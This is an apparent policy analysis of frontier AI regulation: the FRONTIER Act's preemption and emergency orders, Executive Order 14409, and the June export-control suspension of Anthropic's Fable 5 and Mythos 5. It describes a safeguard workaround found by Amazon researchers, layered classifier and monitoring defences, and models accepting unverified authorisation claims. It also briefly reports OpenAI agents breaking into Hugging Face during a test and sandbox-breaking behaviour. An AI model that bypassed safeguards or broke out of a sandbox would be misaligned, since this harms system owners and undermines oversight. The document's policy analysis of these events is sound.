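A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to make it. This gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find. The bill would also protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. Few organisations would take the work without some protection, but this much protection leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main penalty for a poor assessment.

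The standard that verifiers would apply is a bigger problem. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, although many people would think a 1% chance of such a disaster far too high. If the true chance is 10%, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model fails. Narayanan and Kapoor object to arguments from catastrophe in general because nobody can measure such probabilities reliably. The same problem applies here, so two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

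The bill would also take a while to have much effect. If it became law on 1 March 2027 and officials used the full 180 days allowed, they would issue the licensing rules in late August. Large developers would have until March 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Even if the department licensed a verifier as soon as the rules came out, the very large developers could wait until August 2028 to retain one. The sponsors seem to doubt that there will be enough verifiers, since the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the state of the verifier market.

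A developer that broke the reporting rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of each violation. The US attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. In an emergency, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model.

### Which state laws the bill would displace

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still pass general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

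"New" obligations might be those created after the Act, in which case the clause would not affect SB 53, or those that the Act itself doesn't contain. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets, so the sponsors evidently wanted it to affect existing statutes. But a court would start from the words of the Act and might not read the clause that way.

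The clause could also affect developers far below the frontier. The first two areas concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by reference to frontier models. The third covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not it is a frontier model. If a state required the maker of a small medical model to report serious failures, the maker could argue that the federal Act had displaced the requirement, even though the Act itself would not require the company to report anything. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and Congress could fix it by adding one word.

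The June draft limited its preemption of state laws to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption. The July bill names its three subjects more precisely, but its preemption, in Section 9, has no time limit.

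A Utah bill shows which state requirements the FRONTIER Act would block. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a frontier bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia that used California's compute threshold. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days and publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably use. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". If Fiefia reintroduced the bill after the FRONTIER Act became law, Section 9 of the Act would bar Utah from requiring the safety plan and incident reports, but not the child protection plan.

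### The November rewrite and its prospects

The proposal that Trahan summarised on 19 November would turn Section 9 into "floor preemption", in which federal law sets only a minimum. She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues report, citing Politico, that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work.

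A federal floor would not necessarily protect every state law at risk of preemption. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the bill's 72-hour deadline, so it would presumably be preempted. The same would be true of the incident reports in HB 286. Mandatory audits like those in Illinois would survive if they required more than the federal ones.

Laws that are stricter in one respect and looser in another are hard to compare. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that injured someone. A court could compare the laws as a whole and strike down the state's, or compare them provision by provision and keep the shorter deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody has to decide what counts as "more protective".

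Technology companies would rather have one national standard, and the CCIA has campaigned for it. A federal floor would leave them with several sets of rules, though a developer could probably satisfy most states by following the strictest set everywhere. California's law already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting, so a company wouldn't have to meet two standards for the same incident.

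When the new Congress begins in January, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 has been with House committees since 23 July and will lapse when the current Congress ends, so someone will have to reintroduce it. Trahan may do so without Obernolte.

The new majorities make it fairly likely that the House could pass a bill with a floor. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. President Trump would then have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. His administration has asked Congress to displace state laws it considers burdensome and has fought a Republican's bill in Utah, so it would probably want stronger preemption in exchange for his signature.

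The most recent public discussion doesn't suggest quick progress. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a panel held in Washington on 1 December. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, didn't expect one to be signed in that time. Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia also said that Utah lawmakers were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Schruers wanted lawmakers to define what an audit measures before requiring one. Both concerns apply to the federal bill.

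States may act first. The November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to bring his proposal back.

### The rules for everyone else

A business that only uses AI has to follow use-based rules, and these vary a great deal from place to place.

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. It also requires employers to tell people that they are using AI for these purposes.

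Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further by requiring both the makers and the users of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it, but Colorado replaced the law before a court ruled. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, mainly requires businesses to tell people when they use automated systems to help make important decisions about them. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A notice can help a rejected applicant challenge a decision, but it doesn't ensure that anyone tested the system for bias before using it.

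The federal government has tried to restrict state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to displace state law. The FRONTIER Act would restrict states less, because its savings clauses would leave most state rules about using AI in place.

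The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on use. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and some medical uses, and places duties on both the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models have stayed in force, so for more than a year the EU will regulate frontier models while most of its rules for the high-risk uses that affect people every day have yet to take effect.

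### Four cases

A Chicago bakery that uses a frontier model in its website chatbot to answer questions about opening hours and cakes has no duties under the frontier laws, because it didn't train the model. It wouldn't have any under the FRONTIER Act either. It still has to obey consumer law. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts, the bakery can't expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada and ordered it to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. In the EU, the chatbot's supplier must also make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. If the bakery started using the same model to sort job applications, it would also have to follow Illinois's hiring rules.

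A hospital buys a tool that decides which emergency patients to see first. The stakes are much higher than in the bakery, but the hospital is still a deployer and not a frontier developer. In the EU, the AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the tool, keep its logs and watch for problems. These duties start in December 2027, or possibly August 2028 if the tool is high-risk because it is also a medical device. Existing medical device law applies in the meantime. The United States has no general equivalent to the Act, so a hospital there would look to rules on medical software, malpractice, privacy and discrimination. A state could regulate the hospital's use of the tool even if the FRONTIER Act passed. It is less clear whether the state could require the tool's developer to report failures,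 because Section 9 is loosely worded.

The start-up's case is harder. Suppose it downloads an open-weight model with 1 trillion active parameters, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of legal correspondence. By the usual formula, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.0005% of the original compute.

The start-up falls far below the EU's threshold for becoming the provider of a modified general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Here that would be 4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 67,000 times what the start-up used, and reaching it would mean training on almost 7 trillion tokens. If the start-up didn't know the original figure, it could use a third of the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models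 instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and would still be far below. A company that crossed the threshold would be responsible only for its modification and wouldn't have to document the whole original model. The start-up remains responsible for the product it sells, so it could still have high-risk duties if it built, say, a hiring tool.

American law is less clear. Under both SB 53's and the FRONTIER Act's definitions of a frontier model, the original run could count towards the start-up's total. But SB 53's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". The start-up used only 6 × 10²⁰ operations itself, so it has a good argument that California's law doesn't cover it. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity that has trained a frontier model using enough compute, without specifying whose compute counts.

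If the start-up did count as a federal frontier developer, it would be in the lowest tier. It would have to publish a report about its model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If it didn't, it could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The report about the model isn't very demanding, but a ten-person company may not realise that it has to publish one. Congress should copy either California's wording or the European one-third rule.

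The one-third rule relies on compute, which is a poor measure of what a modification does. Someone who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may need very little compute and so wouldn't become its provider under the guideline, while a company that uses far more compute to teach a model Portuguese might. A good reason to have the rule is that it is easy to apply and keeps thousands of harmless businesses from being treated as providers, but it can't be used to identify the modifications that matter most for security.

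The last case is a frontier laboratory with annual revenue of $20 billion. In California, it already has to publish a framework and a report on each new model, and send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months. It also has to deal with the EU's AI Office. Under SB 53, a system card counts as the model report, so a company that already publishes detailed cards has little extra to write. Suppose the laboratory learns on a Monday morning that an intruder has copied a model's parameters, but nobody has been hurt. California wouldn't require an incident report. The EU code would require one by Saturday, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require one by Thursday. The bill would also require the laboratory's verifier to send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that the theft had invalidated an earlier favourable assessment.

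### Do the costs reach ordinary users?

Some of the cost probably reaches customers, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The effect on prices is likely to be small. If the laboratory spent $100 million a year on complying with frontier laws and passed all of it on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.5%, or 10 cents on a $20 monthly subscription. Actual costs could be several times higher without the bakery noticing. A smaller developer might have to raise its prices more, though competition might prevent that.

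Contracts could matter more than prices. A developer that has promised regulators it will prevent certain uses will want its customers to promise the same, and may ask for the right to monitor them or close their accounts. A start-up's customers might ask it to confirm in writing that it isn't a frontier developer, and the legal advice could easily cost it more than any rise in the price of AI. Users may also benefit. A hospital choosing between two suppliers could read their published audits, which it could never have carried out itself.

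The existing laws give developers little reason to delay a release. California lets developers publish the model report on the same day as the model. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer that released a model confidentially for security reasons postpone publishing its report, provided that it sent the report to the Commerce Department. The act's audits and verification would run alongside a company's work without requiring approval before each release, although an emergency order could stop a release. No law required the best-known frontier delay so far, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Regulation can delay products, but when Apple held back some AI features from the EU in 2024, it blamed competition law.

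Schruers told the December panel that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. This is plausible, but he was describing a conflict in online safety laws, which require companies to check users' ages but also restrict the data they could use to do it. A small business is much more likely to face rules like those than SB 53.

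Better evidence may be slow to arrive, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and New York's law hasn't taken effect. From January 2027, California will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents and whistleblower reports, and its Department of Technology will recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions. None of these documents has to include what developers spent on compliance or how much of that cost they passed on.

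## When can the US government review or withdraw a model?

In early December 2026, the US government could review a frontier model before release only if the developer agreed, and no AI statute gave it the power to withdraw one. But in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days, and no court ruled on whether this was legal. A developer thinking of refusing a "voluntary" review therefore can't rule out similar action against it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would create an explicit emergency power, with limits that the June action lacked.

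### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump's order of 2 June gave several agencies 60 days to create the classified cyber test and a framework for using it. If a model crosses the test's threshold, the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and other officials.

The framework is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", and they can work with the government to choose those partners.

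Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to the public in May. The government's access could begin on 30 January, because the 30 days are counted back from the first release to partners. Officials could therefore know about the model for three months or more before the public gets it.

The choice of partners may matter as much as the testing. A bank with early access can use the model to find and fix flaws in its systems before attackers have anything comparable, while other banks have to wait. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for choosing between banks. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies can coordinate their searches for software flaws and distribute the fixes.

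The order doesn't let officials delay a release if the test results alarm them. The final clause of its section on frontier models rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model couldn't sue under the order.

The threshold covers cyber capability but not biology, so a model that was poor at hacking would not be covered even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. The leading general-purpose models tend to be good at both, which narrows this gap. But the order doesn't require anyone to test a covered model's biological abilities, and it doesn't cover specialised biological tools at all.

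The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies other possible gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats would also be a new target for attackers. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for any to run the clearinghouse.

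### A framework that few people have read

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework was not classified, unlike the benchmarks and thresholds. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

In August the White House previewed the final version for selected technology companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked for the final version to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group.

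The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders didn't know: which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No one seems to have reported its release since. Britain's AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra, so the framework evidently hasn't ended all sharing with allies.

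An article in Tech Policy Press suggests supplementing the secret benchmarks with a simple public compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The developer of a small medical model, for example, could then see that the process didn't apply.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

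On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

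The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government's account came mostly from unnamed officials. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they say that the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model and that Anthropic did not take their concerns seriously enough. A source close to the company disputed this, saying that officials gave no details on the first call and just asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything.

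Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, played down the flaw. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

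After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic gave a slightly more serious account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7.

If Anthropic is right, the suspension took almost nothing away from attackers. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the cases in Amazon's report, not everything the technique might have unlocked. Officials may also have reasoned that if researchers could find one bypass within three days, someone would soon find a worse one. Anthropic expects people to eventually find universal jailbreaks, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. The government has not given a public account detailed enough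 to show which side was right.

### What the suspension did to ordinary customers

Anthropic said that the government had in effect recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer of Anthropic that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It said the directive had cut off its software developers in Canada and disrupted its business. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* quotes Legion as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

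That is a claim in a lawsuit, and it seems exaggerated. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The lasting damage was probably to confidence, because a company that builds an everyday application on the newest model now knows it can lose that model in an evening over a security problem unrelated to its product.

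### An unusual use of export law

Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country, but they can also cover sharing technology with a foreign national inside it (a "deemed export"). Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

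Mayer Brown considers the department's use of these powers novel. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered models' weights but not the models themselves. Fable's customers never received its weights. They sent requests to Anthropic's computers and got answers back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said this kind of remote use is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export law to remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power.

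The letter's geographical scope was also unusual. Lutnick covered every foreign national, including a programmer in Canada, while the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for its worry about foreign military intelligence.

Legion argued that the directive exceeded the department's authority. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no court ruled on the question. A future secretary could send a similar letter, and neither the government nor the developer could be confident of winning in court.

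### How the suspension ended

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote a second letter allowing certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than the public version, therefore came back first, for a small group of defenders, while the public version remained unavailable. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, told Fortune (2026) that over two weeks officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

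The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments.

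Anthropic also published a longer list of promises. It would give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and its staff would help with the tests. It would share its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this cooperation had started long before June, but Anthropic made these promises after two weeks under a licence requirement, and they cover much of what the order had made optional.

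To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the case for withdrawing the model from everyone looks weaker, though strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

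### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The argument over this kind of government power is mainly about procedure. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model.

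The FRONTIER Act would supply one. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. There are two kinds of order:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
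- A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.

Every order would have to state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, in which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington. A developer that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, according to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation.

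| | Order 14409's framework | June 2026 directive | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can take a model offline** | No | Yes, in effect | Yes |
| **Standard** | Classified cyber threshold | Risk to national security, including use by foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Reasons** | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | None in the letter | Stated in the order |
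| **Time limit** | Up to 30 days of early access | "Until further notice" | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| **Going to court** | No right to sue under the order | One lawsuit, dropped before a ruling | Hearing, then federal court |

The time limits would not have shortened the June suspension. A provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, almost four weeks longer than the actual suspension. A final order could then have run until 25 October, and the secretary could have renewed it.

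The other limits would probably have mattered more. Lutnick would have had to state the basis for his order and the conditions for lifting it, so Anthropic would have known on the first evening what to fix. He would also have had to show an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been hard if Anthropic is right that the technique gave users nothing they couldn't get from Claude Haiku 4.5.

Unlike the June directive, an emergency order could stop a developer from using a model internally. That would have been relevant in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

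But unless Congress prevents it, a secretary who could not show a catastrophic risk might send another export letter instead, because that power has fewer conditions. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override to apply to any restriction on a model, whichever law the government uses.

### The White House accord

In late September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord pledging to strengthen internal oversight of their models, but it has no legal force. On 3 December, company representatives met administration officials and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

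By 31 December 2026, each company is supposed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, it is supposed to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that January date to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

The companies also agreed to announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes this part of the White House statement at greater length than CNA does. The controls are to monitor models in areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity", so the accord at least mentions biosecurity, which Order 14409 leaves out. But their stated purpose is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected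 ways, which would help prevent another Hugging Face breach but has much less to do with a person asking a model for help with a biological virus.

Anyone will be able to check in January whether the companies have hired auditors. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge, because the accord's reported terms don't specify what an auditor must examine or publish. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the government license the bodies that assess the largest developers. The accord's reported terms also don't let officials stop a release, although after what happened in June, a company might hesitate to break a promise to the White House.

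### Has voluntary review become licensing?

Two weeks after the Fable directive, OpenAI was planning to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In a post that Sobhan quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

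The think tank concludes that the government now runs a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, had already reached the same conclusion. Lutnick's own words support this view. When he lifted the controls on Fable 5, he said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Fox Business' sources also say the government told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order.

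An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not have used the order to create a mandatory licence without authority from a statute, and predicts that courts would quickly stop any attempt. The directive didn't strictly contradict the order, because the clause disclaiming licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and Lutnick relied on export law. But a developer deciding whether to accept a government request will care more about what officials might do than about which law they would cite.

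"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description for the two models released in June, because officials decided who could use each model and when the public could have it. What has happened since August is less clear, because nobody outside the process can read the framework or see how officials apply it. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to be careful with GPT-5.6. An ordinary licensing system would at least have public criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal.

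### Speed, secrecy and arbitrary power

Officials have good reasons to act quickly. The ARTEX attacks showed how fast intruders can move, so waiting for a hearing could do a lot of harm if a flaw in a popular model really gave users advanced hacking skills. Publicly describing the flaw before anyone fixed it would also teach attackers how to use it.

That justifies keeping the details from the public, but not from the developer. Anthropic could not fix the problem without knowing what the government had seen, and the company says the letter contained no specifics. Secrecy meant to limit the danger may therefore have prolonged it by delaying a fix.

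Unexplained decisions are also hard to tell apart from favouritism or revenge. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back a model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened.

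Anthropic's other dispute with the government makes the worry more concrete. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. In August, a judge in Northern California found that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a divided appeals court panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a related case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither decision concerned the export directive, which may have been unrelated to the dispute, but the government had given no reasons that would have let an outsider rule out a connection.

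### Who gains from an unclear process

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had a chance to shape the framework by commenting on the draft. Consulting them made sense, since they build many of the models it is likely to cover. Keeping the final version from smaller developers is harder to justify, because they can't prepare for a review without knowing what it involves. A start-up with only one model also might not survive 18 days without it, whereas a large company can survive that long without its best model.

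The episode began with one company's report about another company's product. Amazon told Fox Business that governments often ask for its advice on security risks, and nothing suggests it acted in bad faith. But if such a report can get a model suspended within days, companies have a new reason to look for flaws in their rivals' models, and the government needs a rule about how serious a flaw must be to justify a suspension. After the suspension, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks, partly because governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

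Foreign developers could benefit too. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. The 18-day interruption probably didn't lead many customers to switch. But according to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. Longer or more frequent suspensions would strengthen their argument.

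### Free speech

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they publish. Nobody yet knows how far the First Amendment protects AI models. The argument for protecting a model's algorithms is probably stronger than the one for protecting its parameters, which are numbers that people can't read as a message. What people write with a model's help probably has some protection too.

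A prior restraint can still be lawful if it has adequate procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to prove its case, act within a short time and get a prompt decision from a court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders follow a similar pattern, although they can keep a lawful product off the market for 45 days, which is a long time. The June directive had no time limit and put the burden on Anthropic to apply for a licence.

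The reason for a restriction matters too. Officials might ask a developer to block working exploit code to prevent break-ins, but they could also try to control speech by asking it to change what a model tells people about politics. The Center for American Progress fears that this administration, which has already issued an order against "woke AI", could secretly demand such political changes as a condition of release. There is no public evidence that it has done so. But while the framework remains unpublished, the public would probably learn of such a demand only if the developer or an official revealed it.

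## Can dangerous functions be restricted without restricting ordinary users?

Developers can block most dangerous requests without most customers noticing. Many of those who do notice, such as security staff, biologists and students of either subject, have good reasons to ask. A developer can serve one model under several sets of rules, with tight filters for the public and looser ones for people it has vetted. This let Anthropic release models to the public that were at least as capable as the one it withheld in April. But the company then decides who counts as a defender, which disadvantages individuals and small firms most. Checks on DNA orders and faster software repairs have almost no effect on ordinary AI users, and they work whichever model an attacker has.

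### One model under several sets of rules

Suppose someone asks a public model to write an exploit for a known flaw. A classifier first estimates whether the request falls into a blocked category. If the request passes, the model may still refuse because of its training, and another classifier can check the answer. Later, automated monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in the account's activity, and staff may review what it flags.

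None of these steps can establish whether the user has permission to attack the system. Users can easily mislead models about this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverified claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Developers therefore check identity outside the conversation before loosening any restrictions.

Anthropic and OpenAI loosen their safeguards in different ways. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Anthropic relaxes some of the safeguards for Mythos users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which describes the company's programme for vetted defenders, reports a test of advanced cyber requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and only 2.0% with the system-level filters off, because the model had also been trained to refuse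 such requests. OpenAI had to train a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%.

A user whose request is blocked can still get an answer. When Fable 5.2, the November successor to Fable 5.1, blocks a request, an older model answers instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). With the original Fable 5, users saw a message when this happened. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's classifiers also flagged requests about distillation and about building cutting-edge AI, so a developer can evidently use the same filters to protect its business as well as the public.

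Anthropic also sells some of the restricted ability through Claude Security, a service running on Mythos 5.2 that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, which a person has to approve. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use it without joining a vetted programme. It gives customers the defensive results without open-ended access to the model, which seems a good compromise for companies that only want to fix their own software.

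### Three releases compared

| | Mythos Preview | Fable and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public version** | None | Fable, with strict filters | Astra, with standard safeguards |
| **Vetted version** | The model, for defensive work | Mythos, with fewer safeguards | Astra, with fewer refusals |
| **Who chooses the vetted users** | Anthropic | Anthropic, working with the US government on the highest cyber tier | OpenAI |
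| **What ordinary users lose** | Everything, including harmless abilities | The best model's help with exploits, penetration testing and most biology research | Advanced cyber help |

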